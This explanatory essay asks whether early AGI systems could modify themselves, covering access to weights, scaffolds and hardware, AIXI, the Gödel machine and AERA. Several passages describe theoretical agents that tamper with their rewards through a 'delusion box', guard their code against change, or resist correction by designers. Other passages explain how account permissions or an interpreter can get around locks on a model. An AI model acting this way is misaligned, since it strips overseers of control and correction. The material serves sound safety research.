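# Whether the first AGI systems will be able to optimise themselves: designs that allow or deny access to code, weights and hardware

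## What a system would have to change in order to improve itself

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. An old assumption holds that such a system would rewrite its own program, become more capable, and use the added capability to rewrite itself again. Whether it could do that depends on its platform, meaning everything it runs on and consists of: chips, operating software, program code, the learned numbers inside a neural network, and the permissions that govern all of these. A system might be very good at designing AI and still have no way to alter itself. Whether the first AGI systems will be able to optimise themselves therefore depends partly on their intelligence and partly on which parts of the platform they can change and who could give them access to the rest.

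### Good's machine and the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good published the classic version of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, this machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

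Good's machine designs other machines. His argument doesn't require it to have access to its own code, and would still hold if no machine in the series could be changed after it was built. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles he declined to guess at. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

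The idea of a machine that works on itself owes more to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In 2007 he described a "seed AI", which he defined as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement" (reprinted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He claimed that true recursive self-improvement would appear only after the program had general intelligence and a good understanding of its own workings. The entry on seed AI at LessWrong, a discussion site, makes a broader claim, in which the program starts with minimal intelligence and repeatedly rewrites itself until it reaches the human level and perhaps passes it.

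A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, adds that self-improvement would be harder for architectures that were not designed for it, such as neural networks. Developers went on to build neural networks rather than seed AIs, so Good's guess about what the machines would be made of was the better one.

Access is also central to Yudkowsky's later work. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated Good's thesis as a question about how much more intelligence a system gets back when it invests its intelligence in larger, faster or better-designed brains. People invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the low-level algorithms that their neurons run. He argued that an AI that could do these things should grow far faster than human civilisation has. An AI that cannot make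 such changes is in roughly the human position, except that it can run in many copies and may be able to help build its own replacement.

### The layers a system could change

In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) described an AI as a stack, with hardware at the bottom, goals at the top, and learning and code in between. They counted around thirty sublevels at which improvement could happen. They expected diminishing returns on each, but thought the gains might multiply across levels, so that many modest optimisations could take a system past human ability without recursion. For the systems of 2026, a shorter list is enough: prompt and memory, scaffold, weights, training method, and chips.

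A language model's prompt and memory are text that it reads before it answers, so a new note changes what it does later. A comment on the newsletter Interconnects, posted in the name of an AI agent that helps with somebody's daily life, describes a list of rules the agent keeps, each added after a mistake. Rule 8 was added after the agent said a restaurant was booked when it had only sent the request.

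The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls it the harness. The survey considers a change to the harness the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself, because the harness can be read and edited from outside, including by the agent. For example, an agent that has converted the same supplier's invoices step by step forty times might write a short script for the job and add it to its tools. Phil Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this from retrying a task. An agent that edits its output and reruns a test starts the next task as the same agent, but after a lasting change such as a new tool, "future tasks run through a different system".

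Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. If an insurance company trains a chat model further on a few thousand letters corrected by its staff, the training changes the weights, and the model then writes in the company's style without being told to. A model that is trained on its own successful answers has taken part in changing itself.

The training method is the code and the recipe that produce the weights. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) describes autoresearch, a project from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets AI agents work directly on processors to lower a model's error on a test set. Everything else runs on chips, including specialised ones such as Google's tensor processing unit, which its engineers designed for neural networks. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that specialised chips of this sort would bring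 a gain of 100 to 1,000 times, but would take at least a month and require money and a chip factory.

These layers differ in how long a change lasts and which system it benefits. A note or a tool can keep helping the same agent indefinitely. A better training method does not improve the model already running, only a successor trained with it. Better chips have to be manufactured and installed, but the existing model may then run on them unaltered.

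### Three ways of keeping a layer closed

Some designs give a system no way to change the layer it would need to improve. If a pocket calculator's program is stored in read-only memory, no sequence of keys will alter it. Most language models in use today have frozen weights in the same sense, because they use the weights to compute the next word and no step of that computation changes them.

In other cases a route to changing a layer exists, or could easily exist, but the system cannot read the layer. The weights may be on servers that the agent cannot query, and the training code in a repository that it cannot open. Turchin and Denkenberger list access to one's own source code among the necessary conditions for self-improvement, and they count the ability to understand the code and write more of it as part of access. The need for understanding matters for weights, because a reader can learn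 very little from a file of many billions of unlabelled numbers. Concealment alone is also an imperfect barrier, since a system that can write to a layer it cannot read could make random changes and keep whatever scores better, which is more or less how evolution improved brains.

Or the system may see the layer and have the means to change it, but lack permission to write to it. For example, an agent's account may be able to read the scaffold's code but not save changes to it, or an engineer may have to approve each change the agent proposes before it takes effect.

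If a model's weights are frozen and the system has no mechanism for updating them, an administrator can't enable learning by changing a setting, because somebody first has to build that mechanism. If the mechanism exists but the system isn't permitted to use it, whoever set that policy can reverse it in minutes without altering anything else about the system. Hiding a system's internals from it is also mostly a policy choice, though the weights would still be hard to understand if the system were allowed to read them.

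Whether a frozen model can reach its own weights and training code depends on how it is connected to other systems. If it is given a terminal on a machine that stores both, it can reach them through that terminal, even though its internal arithmetic hasn't changed. If the model is competent enough to use the terminal, only the permissions of the account it runs under can stop it from changing them, so what looks like a limit of the model may easily be a limit of the account.

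### When a change counts as improvement

Access allows a system to change itself, and plenty of changes are useless. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels:

- Modification alters the code without making it any better at its task. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves constantly, only to avoid detection.
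- Weak self-improvement makes the system better at its task but leaves its basic algorithm alone, and the gains soon dwindle. Yampolskiy's example is a program that optimises other programs for speed, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.
- Recursive self-improvement makes the system better at improving itself, to the point where it could replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so repeatedly. In 2015 he knew of no working example.

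Under this scheme, engineering a faster kind of memory counts as recursive improvement, but buying more memory does not, because it leaves the system no better at making improvements. Yampolskiy still expects hardware mainly to add speed, and thinks improvement in the ability to improve has to come from new algorithms.

A system that modifies itself needs an evaluator to determine whether the new version is better. The evaluator can be a proof, a test suite, a benchmark or a person. Evaluation can take a lot of work even where success is clearly defined, as it is in chess but not in most intellectual work. Turchin and Denkenberger report that confirming a 1 per cent gain in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games against the old version. Their figure is, if anything, too low, since 5,050 wins to 4,950 losses is only one standard deviation from an even score.

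Yampolskiy also questions the word "self", because a system that improves recursively may have lost most of its original source code after a few generations, which makes it unclear what has improved. He suggests reading "recursive self-improvement" as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which a system creates a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes a similar view in a footnote, using "self" in the purely structural sense that the process refers back to itself.

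That settles the philosophy by merging two things that the question of access needs to keep apart. A laboratory could refuse a model any write access to its own weights and still have it write the code that trains the next model. The model would be unable to modify itself, and AI would be improving AI all the same. Yampolskiy preserves some of the difference when he calls improvement "direct" if the system is responsible for every modification, and "indirect" if people or other systems share the work. He leaves open whether certain parts, such as the encoded goals or the module that verifies changes, must stay fixed from one generation to the next. (The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, exempts no part of its program.)

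### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

Nearly everyone who uses the term means improvement that helps produce further improvements, but they disagree about how much feedback it takes. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, sorted the usages in 2026. Some people, including Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any feedback from what models can do to the improvement of models. Lambert requires enough feedback to make growth faster than exponential. His essay sets three conditions: the loop is closed, it amplifies itself, and it keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three from being met, resulting in what he calls "lossy self-improvement".

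In *When AI builds itself* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and they add, "We are not there yet". According to Cunningham, Clark has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity speeds up and compounds. A laboratory whose model writes most of its code has therefore achieved recursive self-improvement in Karpathy's sense but not in Anthropic's. Much of the public argument over whether recursive self-improvement has "started" is about which definition to use.

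Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded self-refinement, usually with people auditing the results. The evaluator is therefore another component that a system may or may not have access to.

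Another approach is to measure the feedback rather than debate what to call it. Yudkowsky had compared the problem to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction dies away if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average and grows if it leads to more than one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where a small gain in AI research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. This point does not correspond to a particular level of intelligence, because it also depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the loop as a chain of elasticities, each the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Because the elasticities multiply, one low elasticity can weaken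 the whole loop. They roughly calculate that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

### What the first AGI systems will run on

"AGI" has no agreed threshold either. Lambert mentions a colloquial one, a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, but says it settles little because models are jagged. Their strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, so they may never look like a replacement worker, even where using a model is better than working with a person. Turchin and Denkenberger had already argued that no single number could capture an AI's intelligence, which they described as a spread of success rates over all possible tasks. Some commentators think existing models reached AGI a while ago.

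Without an agreed threshold for AGI, nobody can identify the first AGI system and inspect its platform. The frontier models of late 2026 are the best available evidence of what it will run on, or already runs on. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that all current frontier models use the Transformer, a neural-network architecture. If AGI comes from continued work on models like these, its weights, scaffold and training code will probably be arranged much as theirs are, with a company holding the permissions. Anthropic also says that progress might stall until someone finds an architecture to replace the Transformer. In that case, today's models would be weaker evidence, and designs from outside that family, including some built around self-modification, would matter more.

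## AIXI and the Gödel machine: no access and full access

AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter defined around 2000, has no access to itself, because nothing in its equations represents its own program. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003), can rewrite all of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Neither is practical to build as specified, but because both are defined exactly, researchers can prove things about what an agent's access to its own code would and would not achieve.

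### AIXI's formula

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI outputs an action *a* and gets back an observation *o*, which includes a reward *r* between 0 and 1. The record of everything that has passed between them so far is the history *h*. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write agents of this type as three equations that feed into one another. For AIXI they come to:

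$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\, v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \xi(o \mid ha)\; v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\; r_{|h|} + \max_{a}\, v_t(ha)$$

In the first line, the agent picks the action with the highest value *v*, where *ha* is the history followed by that action. The second line gives the value of an action as an average over all possible next observations, each weighted by its probability ξ. In the third line, the value of a history is the reward that came with the latest observation plus the value of the best next action, which is calculated using the second line. The weight *w* is 1 for rewards within a fixed number of steps from the present time *t* and 0 for later rewards, so the calculation includes only rewards within that limit.

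Most of the intelligence is in ξ, which Hutter took from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction:

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{q \in Q_h} 2^{-|q|}$$

Here *Q_h* is the set of all computer programs that, given the actions so far as input, would have produced the observations so far. Each program is a hypothesis about how the environment works, and |*q*| is its length in bits. A program of 10 bits counts eight times as much as one of 13 bits, so AIXI favours simple explanations. When a new observation arrives, programs that predicted something else drop out of the set. AIXI learns only by updating its beliefs in this way, and the formula itself stays the same.

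AIXI has the highest possible score on Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected reward across computable environments and gives more weight to the simple ones. But AIXI sums over infinitely many programs, so a real agent built this way "would compute forever, never taking any action at all", as Orseau and Ring (2012) put it in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*.

### An agent outside its own world

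In AIXI's formula, each program *q* takes actions as input and returns observations. The maximisation that chooses the actions happens outside every *q*. *The Problem with AIXI* describes this separation as a barrier that only sensory bits and action bits can cross.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot arm that can reach the computer AIXI runs on. Some program *q* may correctly predict that the rewards will stop if the arm smashes the computer. But no program can represent the agent choosing worse actions after the computer is damaged, or choosing actions faster after the arm fits a better processor. Whatever happens to the computer, the third equation still uses the best next action, as an undamaged AIXI would compute it. Orseau and Ring point out that for the same reason AIXI cannot predict, even in principle, that its programmers will install more efficient code.

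One proposed fix is to connect the agent's output to its source code. *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers doing this with AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length. The result is no longer AIXItl. One view in the discussion is that it would be AIXItl for the first step, and would then very probably replace itself with something useless, because it starts without a good model of self-modification.

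By its own standards, though, AIXI loses nothing by being unable to change, because it has unlimited computation and already takes the best action that its information allows. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, treats this kind of "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. Only agents that fall short of this endpoint because their computing power is finite can gain from rewriting themselves.

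Several people have tried to bring the agent inside its world. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, adapts Hutter's equations so that a system learns a model of its own calculations of future value. Orseau and Ring go further. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, where other things can alter them, and then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. Their final equation for the value of an agent whose state at time *t* is π<sub>t</sub> is:

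$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the agent's past states into the next one, *u* is the utility of what has happened so far, and γ sets how much each moment counts. The equation has no "max" because the environment computes the agent, which leaves no separate agent to choose actions. The programmers choose only the initial program, up to some maximum length. This agent could in principle improve the device it runs on, which AIXI cannot represent. But universal guarantees no longer hold. When the environment contains the agent's code, rewards can depend on which agent it contains, with one agent getting nothing and every other agent getting the maximum, so no reward-seeking agent does as well as all others in every environment.

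### Whether an agent with access would use it

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any goal-directed system will try to improve itself, because a more capable version would achieve more of its goal. He also expected such a system to protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal would stop working towards the current one. On this view, a chess program would accept a faster search routine but refuse a rewrite that made it play draughts instead.

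In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) gave agents patterned on AIXI the ability to modify their own code. One of the tests, the "Simpleton Gambit", offers an agent an extremely high reward for turning itself into a program that only ever takes some default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry, a utility maximiser would accept, and if it was wrong about the offer, it would be stuck with a very low payoff and unable to do anything about its mistake.

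In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau added a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent overwrite its own observations, including the reward. An agent that maximises reward will use the box once it is sufficiently confident that the box exists. If it expects half the maximum reward without the box, it will use the box by the time it puts the probability that the box exists at two thirds. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code too. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the agent's present program is a simpleton, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. It gets full reward as long as the original program is running, so it has a strong reason to prevent changes to that program. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the one that seeks knowledge for its own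 sake avoided relying on the box.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which feature of an agent makes the difference. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy the agent will follow from the next step. A policy is the complete rule that maps histories to actions, so ordinary learning under one fixed policy does not count as self-modification. In a variant, the agent chooses its next utility function, which scores histories, instead of its next policy. The agent can make any change at any time and knows what the change will do.

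The agent's behaviour then depends on how it calculates the value of an action. In the table, *u<sub>t</sub>* is its current utility function and *u<sub>t+1</sub>* is the one it will have after the action. π is its current policy and π<sub>t+1</sub> is the one that the action installs. *V* is the value of everything that follows, and γ is a discount factor below 1.

| Type of agent | Value of an action | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
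|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | expected *u<sub>t+1</sub>* + γ*V*(π) | Encourages it | Cares only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | expected *u<sub>t</sub>* + γ*V*(π) | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | expected *u<sub>t</sub>* + γ*V*(π<sub>t+1</sub>) | Discourages it | Resists correction |

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. For a hedonistic agent this is the best action, because it scores the future with whatever utility function it will have then. With γ at 0.99, the maximum possible total is 100, and the agent can get all of it by typing the command, without winning a game. The ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy whatever it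 does, so it cannot distinguish a harmless change from a ruinous one. The realistic agent recognises that the modified version would play worse chess, so it does not type the command.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but he assumed that the agent would modify itself only for a strict gain ("why go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement?"). The later proof does not need this assumption, but it covers only the situations the agent reaches, and it does not rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program that supplies its rewards. A realistic agent would also resist its designers if they had specified the utility function wrongly and wanted to change it.

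So Omohundro's claim about goals holds for agents that foresee the effects of a change and judge them by their present goals, and it can fail for others. The theorems are much less relevant to his claim that systems will want to improve, because their agents begin with optimal policies and can compute without penalty, so they have nothing to improve. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that some changes may be beneficial, such as those that save computing time and leave behaviour essentially the same. Orseau and Ring's 2012 paper defines an agent with a fixed number of computing steps per turn and a fixed amount of memory, and for that agent, choosing good future policies for itself is part of acting well. Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest for agents with limited resources, which include every agent anyone could build.

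### How the Gödel machine rewrites itself

Schmidhuber's machine has limited resources and full access to its software. It works as follows.

1. **The initial program.** The machine starts with software *p* in two parts. One is a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm and deals with the environment from the start. The other is a proof searcher, which runs alongside it.
2. **The axioms.** The software includes a set of formal statements about the machine and its situation. They cover how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what each operation costs, which inputs count as reward, what is known about the environment, and what the memory contained at the start, including *p* itself. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms states that a 64-bit counter, which points to the next instruction, goes up by one each cycle unless it overflows or the program jumps. A further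 axiom defines the utility *u* that the machine has to maximise, typically the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of its life *T*:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\,\Big|\, s, Env\Big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of the environment, and μ is the possibly unknown probability distribution of the environment's reactions.

3. **The search.** The proof searcher runs many short programs that construct proofs. It gives each a share of the time in proportion to its prior probability, and doubles the total budget in each round. These programs can extend a proof only through a handful of built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so an invalid step cannot get in.
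4. **The target theorem.** Along with each proof, the searcher produces a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would rewrite *p*. It is looking for a proof that switching at some time *t*₁ beats not switching:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

5. **The rewrite.** When the searcher has such a proof, a checking routine confirms that *t*₁ has not already passed, sets the switch bit to 1, waits for the moment to come, and hands control to *switchprog*. This program may replace the problem solver, the axioms, or the proof searcher that found it.

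Under Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, any rewrite carried out in this way is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. "Globally optimal" here means the best choice given these axioms and this searcher, which may be a long way from the best program that exists. The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of continuing the search, and this already includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also proves that waiting for one of those rewrites would be worse.

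The same reasoning answers an old worry that self-modifying systems would need a learning method, then a method for improving that method, and so on without end. The utility covers the rest of the machine's life, including all its later rewrites, so one proof is enough for every level. The proof requirement also protects the goal, because the machine can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. In this respect the machine resembles the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues.

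### What the Gödel machine cannot reach

*Switchprog* may overwrite everything in memory except the clock and the current input from the environment, which are reserved by the hardware. Because rewards arrive as input, the machine cannot directly write itself a higher reward, but it could still get one by interfering with whatever sends the rewards. Ring and Orseau note that nothing in the design would stop a Gödel machine from using a delusion box.

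Hardware is a more difficult case. Schmidhuber sees no reason why the machine should not extend its own hardware. If it knew that it would run for 100 years, it might prove that spending the first 10 on building a faster computer would be worthwhile. Orseau and Ring reply that, as currently defined, the Gödel machine can neither predict nor control effects on the physical device it runs on. Both can be right, because the definition fixes the rule by which the hardware changes state. The machine cannot represent a change to that rule, but it can represent a second computer as an object in its environment, and could build one and send it work. The fixed rule also prevents it from foreseeing that people will alter its code. At most, as Orseau and Ring suggest, outsiders could submit new code with a proof for the machine to check.

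The Gödel machine also has to pass over any improvement that it cannot prove, even with unlimited time. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and some of these may be of the form "this rewrite is better". Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, because he argues that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong to me as a description of evolution, and also of engineering, where people often adopt changes without proof because they did well in tests.

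The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system built on language models, takes that route and replaces the proofs with benchmark scores.

Self-reference causes a further problem when the machine considers a successor that will also act on proofs. Before approving it, the machine has to prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, this amounts to the machine proving its own soundness, which Löb's theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes how a system with too much power to reason about itself becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while one with too little cannot approve obviously good ones. Schmidhuber's single proof for all levels is valid if the machine finds one, but few such proofs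 may exist.

In practice, the time needed to search for proofs would limit the machine long before the limits of logic did. Schmidhuber shows that his searcher is as fast as any particular proof-finding program, up to a constant factor of 1/*P*, where *P* is the prior probability of that program. If the programming language has 50 instructions and the program is 100 instructions long, *P* is 50 to the power of −100 and the factor is about 10^170. The machine may later rewrite its searcher to remove this factor, but it has to find the first proof with the slow searcher. He expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close, which can prove that it should set off now and work out the details of the route later. Even that proof requires sufficiently accurate axioms about fridges, shops and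 hunger.

### What hiding the code achieves

The Gödel machine needs a complete description of its own program inside that program, which looks impossible, since the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on. The following line of Python shows the way out:

```python
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

When the program runs, it prints itself exactly. The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with a gap at `%r`. The final instruction fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The program uses the template twice, once as instructions for what to print and once as text to print. It never opens the file it is stored in.

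Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises the trick. For any computable procedure *f* that turns one program text into another and always finishes, there is a program *e* such that

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

where φ<sub>e</sub> is the function that program *e* computes. In other words, *e* behaves just as if *f* had been applied to its own text. If *f* turns a text into a program that prints that text, *e* is a self-printing program like the one above. If *f* turns a text into a program that simulates it for a thousand steps, *e* simulates itself.

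A program that is denied permission to read its own file may therefore still have the file's contents. But the theorem guarantees only that some such program exists. A payroll program that wasn't written to contain its own description will not acquire one, so hiding its file does deny it access to its own code.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use Kleene's theorem to ask what a system must know about itself in order to change itself. They define complete directed self-modification as the ability to write any chosen content to any chosen part of one's source, leave the rest as it was, and still be able to do the same again. They prove that a finite system with this ability must be able to produce its own full source, and must do so in the manner of the Python line, with a compact description and some machinery to expand it. The proof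 has two assumptions:

- **Self-containment.** Nothing outside the system supplies it with its own code.
- **Directedness.** The system computes each change itself, from its own source and any inputs it receives. This excludes random mutation and edits by outsiders, though rewards from outside are allowed.

The main step of the proof uses the edit that changes nothing. To make that edit, the system has to output a successor identical to itself, so it must be able to output its whole source. This relies on every modification being written out as a complete new program. A system that patches a few memory cells in place could leave the others alone without being able to output their contents. The theorem's first assumption also limits where it applies. If an operator gives a model its own weights, or an operating system lets a program read its own file, as in most practical schemes for self-modification,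 the system no longer needs an internal self-description.

The paper proves very little about language models, as Zhang and colleagues more or less acknowledge. They know of no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text a model can take in at once. An agent that rewrites its scaffold but not the model inside it modifies only part of itself. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that current self-improvement loops level off partly because the systems lack a complete self-description, but their theorems don't establish this, or that a system with such a description would get better. The proof that it could reach every possible program uses an evaluator that accepts every change, and a companion theorem shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement.

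### Knowing the code and being able to overwrite it

If an engineer burns the self-printing line into read-only memory, it will still print an exact copy of itself, but it can never change its own code. A system that can write to its weights but cannot read them can improve itself only by trial and error. To improve itself deliberately, a system needs some self-knowledge as well as some write access.

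Zhang and colleagues show that a program that can modify all of its own source code can change any rule written there, because the code that enforces the rule is also part of the source. A permanent restriction has to be enforced from outside, by hardware, an operating system or an institution that the program cannot modify.

### Running a better program on top of a locked one

Even a lock in the right place may restrict a system less than it appears to, because a general-purpose computer can treat data as instructions. If a locked program includes an interpreter and has some writable memory, it can write a better program into that memory and run it there. The system as a whole then behaves differently, although the locked code has not changed. A simple pocket calculator cannot do this because it has nowhere to put a new program and no means of running one.

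Computer scientists had designed locked programs of this kind before the Gödel machine. Leonid Levin's universal search uses a fixed procedure to try all possible programs on a problem whose solutions are quick to check, and it is as fast as the best of them up to a constant factor. Hutter's HSEARCH uses a fixed proof searcher to look for programs that provably solve a given problem within a known time, and it spends most of its effort running the best one found so far. Schmidhuber reports that HSEARCH is as fast as the fastest provably correct program, apart from a factor slightly above 1 and an added constant. AIXItl, which is also locked, first examines every proof up to a certain length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. At each turn it then runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate.

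For sufficiently large problems, then, a program that cannot alter itself can perform almost as well as the best possible program. But these methods hide a constant slowdown, which Schmidhuber says is typically far more than 10^1000. AIXItl may have to run as many as 2^*l* programs per turn, where *l* is the maximum program length in bits. If *l* is 100, about thirteen letters of text, that is up to 10^30 programs per action. Schmidhuber's main argument for the Gödel machine is that a searcher with fixed code must always do this extra computation, whereas a searcher that can rewrite itself might avoid it through rewrites it has proved useful.

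Those figures are for blind search. A system that can already design a good program needs extra computation only to run it on top of the old one, far less than blind search requires. Suppose the old program is locked and takes 20 steps to interpret each step of the new one. If the old program sorts a million records by comparing every pair, it takes about 10^12 steps. A better method needs about 20 million, or 400 million with the interpreter's overhead, so it finishes 2,500 times faster. If the new program saves only 10 per cent of the steps, the overhead makes it take 18 times as long as the old one. Memory must hold both programs and their data, so a machine with little to spare may have no room for the new program. The locked program also still controls the hardware, so if it stops every process after one second, the new program can run for only one second.

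## AERA and NARS: systems that learn around a fixed core

Several AGI projects have built working programs that keep a locked core and improve by changing the knowledge stored around it. Researchers call the locked part a cognitive architecture. It is everything that stays the same from one task to the next: how memory is laid out, how knowledge is represented, and the procedures for choosing the next step and for learning. A kitchen robot and a tutoring program could share one architecture and differ only in what they have learned.

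The idea draws heavily on psychology. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, thought that everybody's mind has the same fixed mechanisms, and that most differences in what people do come from their knowledge and goals. In the early 1980s he, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar, an architecture based on this principle, which stored its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules do not settle what to do next, Soar treats the choice as a new problem, works through the options, and compiles the result into a new rule. For example, once a robot has worked out that the stairs are quicker when the lift is busy, it can take the stairs next time without repeating the reasoning. Soar can add thousands of rules, but the mechanism that writes them stays the same.

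A fixed core also helps engineers, who can debug it once and use it for many tasks. If the system learns a false rule, it can replace that rule. A fault in the learning mechanism is worse because it could corrupt everything the system learns afterwards and prevent it from recognising the fault.

### How AERA writes and deletes models

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, comes from Reykjavik University and several European partners. Its designers wanted it to control machinery such as robots and power grids in conditions they could not fully foresee. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) divides AERA into a memory, which the system revises as it runs, and an executive, which runs the programs in the memory and stays as the programmers wrote it.

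The most important of these programs are the models, tiny programs that each link two patterns, a cause and an effect. One model might link "the hand holding an object moves to a place" with "the object is at that place". When AERA observes the cause, the model predicts the effect. When the effect is a goal, the model runs backwards and produces the cause as a subgoal. Another model can specify when this one applies, for example only after the hand has grabbed the object. Because the output of one model can match the input of another, thousands of them can form chains that lead from a top-level goal down to a motor command.

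AERA writes new models after a surprise, which is either a failed prediction or a goal that succeeds when no model predicted it would. The executive keeps a buffer of recent inputs for each goal and prediction. After a surprise, it discards the inputs that existing models use and picks an earlier event from the rest as a possible cause. It then replaces particular values with variables and looks for a simple formula to connect them. Nivel and colleagues describe this kind of explanation as "much closer to guessing than to proving".

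The guesses then compete on their record. If a model has made *e* predictions and *e*<sup>+</sup> of them came true, its score is:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{e^{+}}{e+1}$$

The added 1 lowers the scores of models with few trials. A model that was right in its only trial scores 0.5, while one that was right 99 times out of 100 scores 0.98. Nivel and colleagues give the example of a system learning which bus goes to the university. Two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates both go there, so AERA writes a condition that requires yellow and 19 but allows any plate, with a reliability of 2/3. A yellow 14 and a yellow 15 then go somewhere else, which is evidence against relying on colour alone.

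A model whose reliability falls below a threshold goes into a silent mode. It still makes predictions, and AERA still scores them, but ordinary models no longer act on them. The model can return if its predictions improve, for example because the environment has changed back. If its reliability falls below a lower threshold, AERA deletes it.

### What AERA cannot change

No model can rewrite the executive, which contains the algorithms that run models, score them and build new ones. The models are written in Replicode, a language made for AERA and implemented in C++, according to OpenAERA's home page, *Welcome to AERA*. Rewriting the models does not change the C++ code. Programmers write AERA's top-level goals, or drives, and the system is not allowed to change how it manages its motivations.

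AERA can observe some of its own workings. Each time a model makes a prediction, the executive records this in memory as an input like any other, so AERA can learn models of its own behaviour. It can also adjust some of the executive's settings. When it is short of computing time, for instance, it can raise the reliability thresholds or lower the priority of some drives, even though it cannot rewrite the drives themselves.

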